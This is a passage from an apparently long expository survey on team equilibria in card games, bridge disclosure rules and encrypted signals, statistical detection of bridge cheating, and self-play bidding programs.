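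*Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) kept this saving and added equations. If Player 1 reaches a decision with probability 0.6, the probabilities of reaching it and then taking each possible action must add up to 0.6, and this equality must still hold when both sides are multiplied by Player 2's probabilities. The equations let the software discard many impossible strategies early without ruling out any valid ones.

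Zhang, An and Černý compared the three methods on three-player Kuhn poker, with two partners against the third player. Each player puts in a chip, gets one card and may bet one more chip. The times are for an exact solution:

| Card ranks | Possible endings | Celli and Gatti | Farina and colleagues (2018) | Zhang, An and Černý |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 312 | 6.8 s | 1.2 s | 0.7 s |
| 6 | 1,560 | over 5 h | 12 s | 2 s |
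| 8 | 4,368 | over 5 h | 3.5 min | 4 s |
| 10 | 9,360 | over 5 h | 59 min | 5 s |
| 12 | 17,160 | over 5 h | over 5 h | 10 s |

Most of the improvement came from the extra equations, which cut the newest method's running time with ten ranks from almost three hours to five seconds.

The best strategies mixed fairly few plans, so partners in these games can prepare a small stack of sealed envelopes. One partner may still randomise within each plan. With twelve ranks, the method took 52 rounds, and the final strategy mixed ten plans. In a version of Leduc poker, which adds a shared card and a second round of betting, it took 1,022 rounds, and the final strategy mixed 63 plans. Zhang, An and Černý proved that a team never needs more plans than the opponent has sequences of actions.

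### What the shared coin was worth

In Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, the partners lose an average of 0.014 chips a game if they use a shared coin to correlate their strategies and 0.055 if they don't. Zhang, An and Černý describe this as a gap of 74%, and they found gaps of 59% to 77% with eight to eleven ranks. They conclude that uncorrelated strategies are clearly inferior.

The percentages are large mainly because the losses are close to zero. The difference of about 0.04 chips is less than 1% of the six-chip range between the team's best and worst results. A more serious problem is that the correlated values are exact, but the uncorrelated ones are approximations that may fall short of the best by as much as 1% of that range, or 0.06 chips. That is larger than every measured gap, so the true benefit of the coin could be much smaller than it looks. Theory guarantees that the coin can't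 hurt the team, but this experiment doesn't establish how much it helps.

Celli and Gatti's results also suggest that coordination has a modest benefit. In randomly generated game trees, even a team with no coordination lost very little compared with one that could talk privately during play. But random trees, like the random games of Basilico and colleagues, may understate how much coordination helps in a real card game.

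With twelve ranks, approximating the best uncorrelated strategy took 118 seconds, while computing the best correlated strategy exactly took 10 seconds. This fits the theory, since a single linear program can describe the problem only when partners can use a shared coin to correlate their play.

### A coordinator who has nothing to forget

Joint-plan generation avoids listing all of a team's plans, but it must solve an NP-hard problem in every round. In *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games*, Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) instead restored perfect recall by imagining a coordinator who sees only what all the partners know. This coordinator never sees North's cards, so it doesn't have to forget them before bidding for South.

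A partner's best action depends on a card that the coordinator hasn't seen, so the coordinator issues a *prescription*, a list with one instruction for each card the partner might hold. An example is "bet with a king, and pass with anything else". The partner looks at the card and follows the instruction for it. If the partner bets, the coordinator learns that the card is a king.

The coordinator can be imaginary, because the partners choose the coordinator's whole strategy before the game and each can then work out privately what the coordinator would be saying. The result is an ordinary two-player game with perfect recall, and its equilibria correspond to TMECors of the original. Researchers had already used the same idea for teams without opponents, including in Hanabi.

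The conversion makes the game much larger, because with *A* actions and *S* possible private hands there are *A* to the power *S* prescriptions. Carminati and colleagues (2022) limited this growth by dropping hands that a partner's earlier actions had ruled out. They tested this in a toy game where one partner privately learns one of three facts and makes 14 two-way choices, then the other partner makes one. Dropping impossible hands shrank the converted game from 1.9 trillion nodes to 8.4 million.

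### Building the team belief DAG

A converted game still contains a lot of repetition, because different histories can leave the coordinator with the same decision. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm removed this repetition with the *team belief DAG*. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of one-way steps that never loops back. Unlike in a tree, several routes can lead to the same point.

The graph for the signalling game, in which Player 1 tries to tell Player 2 a hidden bit through a public one, is small enough to build by hand. The team's side has four stages:

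1. Chance picks the hidden bit. The coordinator doesn't see it and must allow for both 0 and 1. This set of possible situations is the coordinator's *belief*.
2. The coordinator chooses a prescription for Player 1. There are four: tell the truth, lie, always send 0, and always send 1.
3. Player 1 sends a bit, and the coordinator updates the belief. A public 0 means that the hidden bit is 0 if the prescription was to tell the truth, and 1 if it was to lie. If the prescription was always to send 0, the hidden bit could still be either. The same three beliefs are possible after a public 1, which makes six in all.
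4. At each of the six beliefs, the coordinator tells Player 2 to guess 0 or 1.

The team's part of the game, drawn as a tree, has 16 endings, four for each prescription. But there are only eight combinations of hidden bit, public bit and guess, so each appears twice. For example, all three can be 0 after "tell the truth" or after "always send 0". What happens next doesn't depend on which prescription led there, so the DAG keeps one copy of each combination. Carminati and colleagues call the version with all the copies the *belief game*.

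A strategy is a flow of probability through the graph. One unit enters at the top, and the amount leaving each belief must equal the amount entering it. The partners' coin-toss scheme sends half a unit through "tell the truth" and half through "lie", and Player 2 guesses differently at the two beliefs that can follow a public 0. The coin is part of the graph from the start, so solving the graph gives TMECors, not TMEs.

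Carminati and colleagues run *counterfactual regret minimisation*, the standard method for poker, on both sides' graphs to find the equilibrium. The two sides play each other repeatedly, and after every round each side calculates how much better each action at every decision would have done so far. It then shifts probability towards the actions it should have used more. The average of all the strategies played approaches an equilibrium.

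Merging makes little difference in the signalling game but a large one in longer games. Carminati and colleagues tested a version of Liar's Dice with two teams of three players and a game tree of 524,225 nodes. Its belief game has 5.9 billion nodes, while the two teams' graphs have fewer than 850,000 connections in total.

Zhang, Farina and Sandholm's DAG also separates situations whenever the partners can tell them apart under the plan they are following, whereas earlier constructions did so only if the partners could tell them apart under every possible plan. In one game that Carminati and colleagues designed to show the difference, the finer separation reduced the graph from 30 million connections to about 1,000.

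### Information complexity

The size of the graph depends less on the size of the game than on how much the partners know that they don't have in common. Carminati and colleagues measure this with a number *k*, the *information complexity*. For each set of situations that a team can't publicly tell apart, they list each partner's most recent information set in each situation. The number *k* is the length of the longest such list for either team.

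In the signalling game, *k* is 3. After a public 0, Player 1 may have seen a hidden 0 or a hidden 1, so Player 1 has two information sets and Player 2 has one. If partners always know the same things, *k* is 1.

Let |H| be the number of nodes in the game tree and *b* the largest number of actions at any decision. The number of connections in a team's graph is at most

|H| × (*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1).

For each of the *k* information sets on a list, the team's plan either never reaches it or reaches it and takes one of at most *b* actions, which gives at most *b* + 1 possibilities. This makes at most (*b* + 1)^*k* combinations, each of which fixes which situations are still possible and what the partners do in them. Counting outgoing connections adds at most another factor of *b* + 1, and summing over the whole game adds a factor of |H|, so the number of connections is O(|H|(*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1)).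 Each round of regret minimisation takes time proportional to that number, so the same bound applies to the time per round.

For the signalling game, the bound allows 27 combinations after a public 0, but only eight can occur, since Player 1 always reaches a decision and Player 2 always has to guess. The bound for the belief game is far worse, because its exponent also includes the depth of the tree.

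If the players on each team always remember which actions their side has taken, as they do when all actions are public, a computer can split every choice into a series of yes-or-no questions, which reduces the factor *b* + 1 to 3. The exponential growth in *k* remains and is probably unavoidable, because under a standard conjecture about the satisfiability problem, no method can achieve substantially slower growth for all games.

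### Where each method stops

Carminati and colleagues compared how long the belief DAG and a 2022 version of joint-plan generation took to solve variants of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls a die, and the players take turns making ever higher claims about all the dice until someone challenges. The times include setup and solving until the remaining error was below 0.01% of the range of payoffs.

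| Game | Teams | Nodes in game tree | *k* | Belief DAG | Joint-plan generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuhn, 4 ranks | 2 v 1 | 601 | 8 | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| Kuhn, 8 ranks | 2 v 1 | 8,401 | 16 | 98 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn, 12 ranks | 2 v 1 | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 bet per round | 2 v 1 | 12,688 | 6 | 0.5 s | 46 s |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 5 bets per round | 2 v 1 | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | over 6 h |
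| Liar's Dice, 4-sided | 2 v 1 | 524,225 | 8 | 2.5 min | 3 h 19 min |
| Liar's Dice, 3-sided | 2 v 2 | 663,472 | 6 | 32 s | not tested |
| Liar's Dice, 2-sided | 3 v 3 | 524,225 | 6 | 15 s | not tested |

The two methods fail on different games. Kuhn poker with twelve ranks has a small tree, but each partner may hold any of twelve cards, so *k* is 24 and the graph doesn't fit into 60 gigabytes of memory. Joint-plan generation solves this game in under two seconds. In the larger Leduc game, long betting sequences make the tree big, but the graph stays manageable because each partner's card has only two possible ranks. The long sequences also make joint plans very long, and joint-plan generation didn't finish in six hours. Joint-plan generation has no results against a second team because the available software handled only two partners against one opponent.

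Zhang, Farina and Sandholm also described the DAG method as generally 100 to 1,000 times faster than an earlier linear program for the same team problem. It is faster, but by less than they suggest. Their own timings mostly show a factor of between 10 and 100, and the linear program ran to its software's default precision while the DAG method stopped at a 0.1% error.

Coordination doesn't always make a team profitable in these solved games. In Kuhn poker with four to twelve ranks, two partners lose slightly to an opponent who acts after them, even when they play their best correlated strategy. In the larger Leduc game, the partners win an average of 0.953 per game. In six-player Liar's Dice, the side that includes the first player averages 0.072 with three players against three, 0.265 with four against two and 0.333 with five against one.

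Of these games, Liar's Dice with two teams of two is the closest to a bridge auction. Partners sit opposite each other, claims must rise, and every claim may reveal something about a hidden die to both a partner and an opponent. But each die in that version has only three possible results, so players have very little to communicate. None of the benchmarks involves taking tricks, so they offer no direct evidence about how defenders should signal.

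### The distance to a bridge deal

When all actions are public and each player's private information comes from the deal, *k* is at most the number of partners times the number of hands each might hold. Carminati and colleagues use this bound to estimate that *k* would be at most 2,652 in Texas hold'em with two teams of two, since each player could hold any of 1,326 pairs of private cards.

A bridge player can receive any of 635,013,559,600 hands, so the same estimate for the auction gives about 1.27 trillion, while the belief DAG ran out of memory at 24. Even the dealer's first call is infeasible to compute, because a prescription would have to assign a pass or one of 35 bids to every possible hand, and the number of possible prescriptions has nearly a trillion digits.

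Card play involves fewer possibilities towards the end of a deal, but the numbers still rise quickly. Suppose each player has two cards left, dummy's are face up, and a defender is about to lead. If we ignore the earlier bids and plays, the defender could hold any of 15 pairs from the six hidden cards. Five of those pairs contain the card led. The defenders' plan might call for that lead from any one or more of the five, so there are 31 possible beliefs about the leader's hand.

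With three cards left, the lead could come from 28 holdings, which makes about 268 million possible beliefs. With four cards left, it could come from 165 holdings, which makes about 5 × 10⁴⁹. A practical program could do better, because earlier bids and plays would rule out many holdings and some cards are interchangeable. Still, the plain belief DAG would be impractical even with only a few tricks left in a thirteen-trick deal.

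### Learning instead of solving

For larger games, researchers have replaced parts of these calculations with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In *Multi-agent coordination in adversarial environments through signal mediated strategies* (2021), Federico Cacciamani and colleagues first let the team play as a single player who remembers everything any partner has seen, and record games from the resulting strategy. Each partner then learns to reproduce their own part of that strategy, using only their own information and a signal the partners share before play.

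This works when the partners differ only in which of each other's actions they have seen. Carminati and colleagues (2022) point out that it fails when partners have private information from other sources, and that convergence is guaranteed only for a limited class of games. Card games are outside that class. A single player who can see both North's and South's cards may bid a slam because the two hands fit perfectly, but North and South cannot know to do the same from a shared signal chosen before the deal.

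Stephen McAleer and colleagues' Team-PSRO (2023) is closer to joint-plan generation. Each team keeps a growing collection of joint strategies. In each round, the program computes how the teams should mix their current strategies, and each team then uses reinforcement learning to find a new joint strategy that does well against the other's mixture. If these new strategies approach the best possible replies, the method converges to a TMECor. A version that stored its strategies in tables converged in small forms of Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. A version with neural networks beat ordinary self-play in a simulated football game far too large to solve.

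The condition on the learned replies matters most. Finding the best joint reply to a fixed opponent is the NP-hard step that slows down joint-plan generation, and a learning program may settle on a poor signalling system without any sign that a better one exists. The process can then stop early, and the resulting strategy will look less exploitable than it is because the program has measured it only against the replies it found.

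## Human partnerships: disclosed agreements, coded signals and cheating

Bridge partners can do most of the planning that equilibrium theory allows a team. They choose a bidding system together, agree on signals and may practise both for years. But the laws of bridge limit what they can keep secret, and players, officials and cheats have tested where that limit lies.

### What partners must tell their opponents

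The World Bridge Federation's revised rules on communication took effect in January 2024. *Law 73* (2024) allows partners to communicate only through their calls (bids, passes, doubles and redoubles) and the cards they play. They must make these without emphasis and without deliberate haste or hesitation. Players sometimes need to think, so the law also covers accidental signals. If North takes a long time to pass, South must carefully avoid taking advantage of the pause, but their opponents, East and West, may draw conclusions from it at their own risk.

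According to *Partnership Understandings*, the Polish Bridge Union (PZBS) copy of Law 40, a pair must make its agreements available to the opponents, including any that the partners never discussed but have learned from playing together. If South has noticed over the years that North sometimes jumps to four spades with only four cards in the suit, South must mention this when an opponent asks about the bid. South need not explain what bridge players in general would infer from the jump.

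A player may still make a bid that nobody expects. North can jump to four spades with a strong hand to mislead East and West, provided that South has no more reason than they do to suspect it. If North does this often, South will begin to allow for it, and the habit becomes an agreement that the pair must disclose.

This condition comes close to the definition of an uncorrelated team strategy. Each partner may randomise, but neither may know more than the opponents about the result of the other's random choice. North and South would break this condition if they secretly tossed a coin before the match and agreed that the jump to four spades shows a weak hand after heads and a strong hand after tails. In a TMECor, they could publish this whole scheme and keep their advantage, as long as the result of the toss stayed secret. But the result determines what the jump means, so South would have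 to reveal it to any opponent who asked, and the coin would then be useless.

A pair that obeys the law is therefore limited to uncorrelated strategies, so its guaranteed payoff is the TME value. However, the cards can provide some of the correlation that the coin would.

### Finding a key in the cards

In *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence*, a 1981 series of articles for *Bridge Magazine*, Peter Winkler showed how partners can hide a message from opponents who know their entire system. The partners need a *key*, a fact that both of them know and their opponents don't. A deal can supply one, because each player's own cards narrow down what the others may hold.

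Winkler's simplest example uses the king, queen and knave (jack) of spades, dealt one each to players A, B and C. A wants to send B the answer to a yes-or-no question while C listens. If C reveals the knave, A can say, "The answer is yes if I hold the king and no if I hold the queen." B holds the other card, so B knows which one A has, but C doesn't. Winkler calls this a *passive key*, because the opponent provided it.

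If C reveals nothing, A and B can try to create an *active key*. Suppose A has the king. A guesses that B has the queen and announces, "I hold the king or the queen." Half the time the guess is right, and B confirms holding the other card without naming it. They can then use the key as before. The other half of the time, B has the knave and has to say so. C, who holds the queen, then knows that A has the king, so the attempt fails.

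A must guess at random for this to work. If players with the king always guessed the queen, and players with the queen always guessed the knave, C could identify A's card from the announcement.

In a real auction, partners need their bids to find the right contract and can't spend any just to set up a key. Winkler therefore built the key into bids that were useful anyway. In the *key-card raise*, a jump to three no trump over partner's opening bid of one heart or one spade shows good support and exactly one of the two highest trumps. The opener usually has the other. An opener who is interested in a slam (a contract to win twelve or thirteen tricks) then bids another suit to say something about *control* of it, meaning a holding, such as the ace or king, that prevents the opponents from taking the first two tricks there. The meaning of that bid depends on the opener's trumps:

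- with the king of trumps, the opener bids a suit to show control of it;
- with the ace of trumps, the opener bids a suit to deny control of it.

Responder can work out which top trump the opener has and so understands the bid. The defenders hold neither card.

Suppose the auction goes one spade, three no trump, four diamonds, four spades. The defender on lead has ♠98 ♥763 ♦K864 ♣J765 and has to choose between hearts and diamonds. Both of these layouts fit the bidding. (They are Winkler's, but the original leader's hand contained two cards that also appeared elsewhere, so it is slightly different here.)

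| Opener | Responder | Best lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ♠AQ764 ♥Q5 ♦J9 ♣AQ82 | ♠K532 ♥AK984 ♦Q5 ♣K3 | Diamond |
| ♠KQ764 ♥J5 ♦AQ72 ♣Q3 | ♠A532 ♥Q4 ♦J3 ♣AK984 | Heart |

With the first pair of hands, the four-diamond bid denied a diamond control, and the defenders can take two diamond tricks immediately. With the second pair, the bid showed a diamond control, and the defenders' two tricks are in hearts. If they lead the wrong suit, declarer can discard both losing cards on dummy's long suit.

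Winkler admits that encryption offers no protection against good guessers. A good leader can also do a little better than guess. In this example, the leader has the king of diamonds, so the opener is less likely to control that suit. Dummy's cards reveal the secret, but the leader has to choose a lead before they appear.

Winkler's scheme is the signalling game from equilibrium theory with a trump honour in place of the coin. Each partner can follow it by looking only at their own hand and the public bidding, without a secret coin toss, so it counts as an uncorrelated strategy. A team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) for bridge could therefore include encrypted bids.

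### How much secrecy a deal contains

Winkler's conventions prompted a more general question: when can two players be certain of sharing a secret, using only a random deal and a conversation that everyone hears? Fischer, Paterson and Rackoff (1990), in *Secret Bit Transmission Using a Random Deal of Cards*, gave Alice *a* cards, Bob *b* cards and an eavesdropper, Eve, the remaining *c* cards. Their simplest method extends the active key:

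1. Alice names two cards, one chosen at random from her hand and one chosen at random from the cards she doesn't have. She doesn't reveal which is which.
2. If Bob has one of them, he says so. Alice and Bob now know which of them has the higher card, while Eve considers both possibilities equally likely. This is their key.
3. If Bob has neither, Eve must have the second card. The players set both cards aside and try again, with whichever partner has more cards left naming the next pair.

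Each failure uses up one of Eve's cards and one of the partners'. If the partners together hold at least two more cards than Eve (*a* + *b* ≥ *c* + 2), she runs out first, so the method always succeeds. Bridge doesn't meet this condition, because the partners have 26 cards between them and would need 28, but the method would fail on only about one bridge deal in 16,000.

Fischer and Wright, in *An Efficient Protocol for Unconditionally Secure Secret Key Exchange*, found a method that works for larger teams and longer keys. On a bridge deal, Alice would first divide the pack into thirteen sets of four, each containing one of her cards, and Bob would say how many cards he had in each. They would then split and combine sets until one set contained just one card from each of them. Fischer and Wright's formula guarantees one secret bit from every bridge deal but narrowly fails to guarantee two.

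With Winkler's three cards, no method can always succeed. Suppose one did, and the same conversation could follow two different deals, one where Alice's message is "yes" and another where it is "no". Because each partner responds only to their own information and what they have heard, the same conversation could also occur if Alice had her card and message from the first deal and Bob had his card from the second. Bob would then misread the message. The method avoids this only if every such combination would give Alice and Bob the same card, and so could never be dealt. Fischer and colleagues show by counting that a perfect method therefore needs at least as many impossible pairs of hands as possible ones. With three cards, there are six possible pairs and only three impossible ones.

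These results assume that partners can exchange messages without penalty. In a real game, the bids needed to extract a secret from the deal may put the partnership at too great a disadvantage.

### Encrypted signals and the rules

Encryption has less of a downside during the play, since a defender has to play some card anyway. *Encrypted leads*, a discussion on the Bridge Base forums, gives a simple example. If the bidding has shown that declarer's side has exactly eight trumps, the defenders have the other five, so one of them has an odd number and the other an even number. They agree that the defender with an odd number plays a high card to encourage a suit, and the one with an even number plays a low card. Both defenders know who is using which code, but declarer doesn't know until later in the play.

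The main authorities prohibit encrypted signals. The WBF (2023) policy for world championships bans signals that declarer cannot read because only the defenders have the key. The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) bans encrypted leads, signals and discards at every level of competition. The ACBL (2025) defines a signal as encrypted if the order of the cards depends on information that only the defenders have, as in the example with five trumps.

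Under this definition, defenders may still let secret information determine the subject of a signal. Suppose dummy has a long suit and no other way to win a trick. The defender without the ace of that suit can show how many cards they hold in it, while the defender with the ace signals something else. Declarer may not know who has the ace, and so may not know what a card means, which is very close to encryption. The league presumably tolerates this because sensible defenders play this way anyway, since the one with the ace needs to know when to take it. Reversing a code according to the number of trumps, by contrast, has no purpose except to hide its meaning from declarer.

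Neither ban covers bidding. On the ACBL's most restrictive chart, which is for inexperienced players, a jump response may show a raise of any strength, and all agreements are legal from the opener's second call on. So an inexperienced pair could apparently use Winkler's key-card raise in an event where an expert pair couldn't use the trump-count signal. Tournament authorities haven't always been so permissive about bidding. Fischer and colleagues report that Britain rejected one of Winkler's conventions.

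Winkler defends encryption on the grounds that it hides no agreement. A player who has three aces and whose partner shows one knows which ace it is, but isn't expected to tell the opponents, because the conclusion comes from the player's own cards. Likewise, opponents who know every detail of the key-card raise lack only the information that comes from seeing a top trump. Law 40 supports this argument because it requires players to explain what they have learned from agreements and experience with their partner, but not to describe their own hands.

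The case against encrypted signals is that declarer should be able to understand the defenders' signals as well as they can, and an explanation of the code isn't much use without the key. Winkler illustrates this complaint in the short story *My Night at the Cryppie Club*, whose narrator becomes very angry during an evening against opponents who fully explain their encrypted bids and leads. A practical objection is that defenders who need time to work out a signal may give away information by pausing. Winkler considered encrypted signals the hardest of these techniques for non-experts, and the ACBL can stop a pair from using any signalling method that they don't play at a steady tempo.

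Winkler's reading of the disclosure rules seems to be the better one, which may be why the authorities needed a separate ban. Whether bridge is a better game without encryption is a matter of taste. The ban complicates comparisons with equilibrium theory because a best strategy for the defenders might include signals they aren't allowed to use. A program could also learn such a signal without anyone noticing, since learned agreements are hard to explain.

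### Detecting a secret channel

Partners who cheat can gain more than they would from encrypted signals, because a private channel also lets them share information they had no legal way to send, as in the game of the spy and the guesser. The WBF wrote in a commentary on the laws that, as came to light in 2015, some world-class players appeared to have exchanged illicit information regularly and deliberately. It conceded that no set of laws could prevent this on its own.

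The European Bridge League accused Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, a leading pair, of signalling through the way they placed their opening leads on the table. Under the alleged code, a vertical card meant that the leader held the ace, king or queen of the suit led, and a horizontal card meant that he held none of them. The code didn't apply when the leader had only one card in the suit. Boonstra and Meester (2024), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, analysed 85 leads from the case. Fantoni and Nunes had placed 45 of them horizontally, and 83 of the 85 matched the code.

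Boonstra and Meester compared how well two hypotheses explain this record. If the players were using the code and followed it 90% of the time, the probability of the exact sequence of placements is

0.9⁸³ × 0.1² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

If the placements had nothing to do with the cards, each lead had some fixed probability *q* of being horizontal. Boonstra and Meester treated every value of *q* as equally likely, which gives

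∫₀¹ *q*⁴⁵(1 − *q*)⁴⁰ d*q* ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁷.

The first probability is about 4 × 10²⁰ times the second. (Boonstra and Meester give the ratio as 4 × 10¹⁹, which appears to be a slip.)

This ratio is not the probability that the players were guilty, and treating it as such is known as the *prosecutor's fallacy*. The odds of guilt also depend on how plausible the accusation was beforehand:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

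Boonstra and Meester leave the starting odds to the court, but say those odds should allow for the number of codes the pair might have used. Suppose a court puts the chance that the pair signalled with the orientation of their leads at one in a million, and considers a million codes equally plausible. The starting odds for this particular code are then about one in a trillion. Even with the smaller published ratio, the evidence raises them to 40 million to one in favour.

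The number of possible codes matters because people who search a record for long enough will find a pattern. There are about 4 × 10²⁵ ways to place 85 cards vertically or horizontally, and an investigator who could invent any rule could explain every one of them. The alleged code is much more convincing than a rule invented to fit the record because it is simple and would tell a partner something useful.

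A more serious limitation is that the calculation compares the code with only one innocent explanation, that the placements were unrelated to the cards. An unconscious habit of putting down certain leads differently could also produce many matches, and the ratio wouldn't distinguish that habit from a deliberate code. The European Bridge League banned both players in 2016, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban in 2018.

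Law 89 of the current laws explicitly allows officials to use statistical evidence to establish or support a charge. The WBF's *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023) announced this law together with the new Law 73. A significant correlation between a player's manner and their own cards can be grounds for a finding of wrongdoing, even if their partner did not use the information. A correlation between a player's unusual choices and the cards held by their partner or an opponent can also be grounds.

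Investigators can look for the second kind of correlation without knowing the code. *Cheating at Professional Bridge* (Schneier, 2016) explains that they look for players whose decisions should turn out badly given what they could legally know, but keep turning out well. This matters because cheats can encrypt their signals too. If a pair used a secret coin flip on each deal to decide whether to swap the meanings of vertical and horizontal, only about half of their leads would match any fixed code, and the orientation test would find nothing. But the pair would still have to act on the information to benefit from it. *Detecting Cheating at Bridge* (2019), an online review of a book by Nicolas Hammond, reports that Hammond also argues for studying results instead of relying on breaking codes.

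Online, investigators usually have no mannerisms to study. In *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, Yan notes that partners can tell each other their cards by telephone or instant message, and proposes using AI to look for traces of this in the record of play. EDGAR, a set of detection programs for bridge, takes a similar approach. According to EDGAR's *Creating Detectors*, the developers first check whether a new detector can separate known cheats from an equal number of pairs they believe to be innocent. They then examine individual deals to make sure it isn't picking up an unusual style, expert play or beginners' mistakes, and run it on thousands of pairs. In the early stages, human investigators confirmed every pair EDGAR flagged. That is encouraging, but less so if the investigators knew which pairs it had flagged, and it doesn't show how many cheats EDGAR missed.

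Screening large numbers of players creates a risk of false accusations even when the test is strict. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a set of lecture slides, gives the chance of a result four standard deviations above normal as 1 in 31,574. If officials tested 100,000 honest bridge pairs against that threshold, they should expect about three to exceed it by luck, and more if they ran several tests on each pair. English investigators of online cheating, writing for the bridge-playing site Bridge Base Online (BBO), describe using statistics as one of several kinds of evidence. Sometimes an incident looked suspicious in isolation but didn't match the rest of the evidence.

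## Programs that learn bridge bidding by playing themselves

A bridge bid can inform partner, propose a contract or reduce the opponents' bidding space, and it often does more than one of these. Opponents can therefore interfere with the information that partners exchange. If a pair wants to stop in three no trump and the opponents always pass, the partners can first make any selection of the fourteen lower bids, which allows 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible bidding sequences. If an opponent opens two spades, only five bids remain below three no trump, and the number of sequences falls to 32, not counting doubles.

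Human players have changed their language to exploit this. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020) point out in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* that an opening bid of two hearts once showed a very strong hand. It now shows a weak hand with long hearts, because players can obstruct their opponents more often than they can use the bid to reach a strong heart contract.

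Learning such a language is difficult because a bid has no value until partner understands it. Fortune (2022) reported that the AI researcher Noam Brown called bidding "the hardest part" of bridge. Programs that learn to bid by self-play have to invent the meanings of bids and the replies to them at the same time.

### Opponents who always pass

In *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yeh and Lin (2016) had the opponents pass throughout so that the partners could bid without interference. They generated 140,000 random deals, using 100,000 for training and 20,000 for the final test. For each pair of partners' hands, they dealt the remaining cards to the opponents five times and averaged each possible contract's double-dummy score over the five deals. The program's penalty was the number of IMPs by which its final contract fell short of the best one. The program started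 with no bridge conventions, and its only inputs were the raw cards and earlier bids.

Most learning programs experiment by sometimes choosing an action at random, but random bids confuse the bidder's partner. Yeh and Lin's program had an average penalty of 2.84 IMPs when it bid at random on 5% of its turns, and 2.76 when it never experimented. The best version favoured bids it had tried less often, and its penalty was 2.70.

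Yeh and Lin also compared auctions of different lengths. The penalty was 2.93 IMPs when the partners could make two bids between them, 2.73 with three, 2.70 with four and 2.74 with five. Most of the benefit of a longer auction came from the third bid, although a better learning method might have made more use of the fifth.

On the same test deals, WBridge5 averaged a penalty of 3.00. This French program uses human conventions and has won the world computer championship several times. The learned program was better by about 0.3 IMPs per deal, but the test favoured it because part of WBridge5's system is designed to obstruct opponents' bidding, and the test had no opposing bidders.

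### Opponents who bid

Rong and colleagues dropped the restriction in 2019. They trained one network to estimate partner's cards from the auction and another to choose a bid using that estimate. Both networks first learned from about a million games between experts, then improved through self-play on two million deals, with a reward based on the duplicate score of the final contract. The program beat WBridge5 by an average of 0.25 IMPs over 64 deals.

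Tian, Gong and Jiang also trained a bidding program in 2019 by self-play, without any human games. In their 2020 paper they trained a stronger version and tested it against Yeh and Lin's program, which they had adapted for auctions with four active players. The new version won by 2.99 IMPs per deal. Yeh and Lin's program had learned to bid against opponents who always passed, and its rule for joining a contested auction was a simple addition, so the result is weak evidence of how well its learning method would have worked with active opponents from the start.

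The table compares the two programs' opening bids with those of the Standard American Yellow Card (SAYC), a simple human system, to show what competition can change. The numbers are high-card points, with an ace worth 4, a king 3, a queen 2 and a jack 1.

| Opening | Yeh and Lin, silent opponents | SAYC | Tian and colleagues, active opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1♣ | 11+ | 12+, 3+ clubs | 10+ |
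| 1♦ | 10+, 5+ hearts | 12+, 3+ diamonds | 8–18, fewer than 4 cards in each major |
| 1♥ | 12+, 5+ spades | 12+, 5+ hearts | 4–16, 4–6 hearts |
| 1♠ | 16+, balanced | 12+, 5+ spades | 4–16, 4–6 spades |
| 1NT | 12+, 6+ diamonds | 15–17, balanced | 12–17, balanced |
| 2♦ | not used | 5–11, 6+ diamonds | 6–13, 5+ diamonds |
| 2♥ | 18+, 5–6 spades | 5–11, 6+ hearts | 8–15, 5+ hearts |

The program whose opponents always passed never opened a weak hand. It had no opposing bids to obstruct, and a high opening would only have left its own side less bidding space to exchange information. The program whose opponents also bid opened one heart or one spade with as few as four points, far fewer than most human players would accept. Competition gives a simple reason for these weak openings, but it may not explain every difference between the programs, because their networks and training also differed.

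It is less clear whether explicitly estimating partner's cards, as Rong and colleagues did, helps. When Yeh and Lin added this task to their training, the average penalty fell only from 2.70 to 2.69. Giving the task more weight made Tian and colleagues' program bid worse. A network that bids well may already extract what it needs to know about partner's hand, so a second objective can interfere with learning to bid.

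### Changing both partners' bids at once

Self-play usually improves each decision assuming that everyone else keeps playing as before. Partners can therefore get stuck in a Nash equilibrium even when they would both do better by changing strategy together. Tian and colleagues' Joint Policy Search (JPS) looks for such joint changes.

Here is an invented example. Opener has an ordinary hand three times out of four and a strong hand otherwise, and may open one spade or two clubs. Responder may then pass or bid four spades. These are the team's points:

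| Final contract | Opener has an ordinary hand | Opener has a strong hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One spade | 1 | 1 |
| Two clubs | −2 | −2 |
| Four spades | −2 | 5 |

Suppose opener always bids one spade and responder always passes, so the team averages 1 point. If responder always raised one spade to four, the average would fall to 3/4 × (−2) + 1/4 × 5 = −1/4. If opener started bidding two clubs with strong hands, responder would pass and leave the team in a terrible contract. If responder started answering two clubs with four spades, nothing would change, because opener never bids two clubs. Neither partner gains by changing alone, but if opener bids two clubs with strong hands and responder answers with four spades, strong hands score 5 and the average rises to 2.

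A program could find this by testing every pair of changes on the whole game, but that would take far too long in most games. JPS instead uses a formula that calculates the effect of a joint change from only the decisions that differ.

Let σ be the old joint strategy and σ′ the new one. For any position *h*, with all cards known, let *v*(*h*) be the team's average result if everyone follows σ from there on. Now imagine that the players use σ′ while an observer keeps forecasting the result with *v*. Before the deal, the forecast is the old strategy's average result. At the end, the forecast equals the actual result, which on average is the new strategy's value. The difference between the two values is therefore the average of all the movements in the forecast along the way:

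value(σ′) − value(σ) = Σ over *h* of P′(*h*) × [ Σ over *a* of σ′(*a* | *h*) *v*(*ha*) − *v*(*h*) ]

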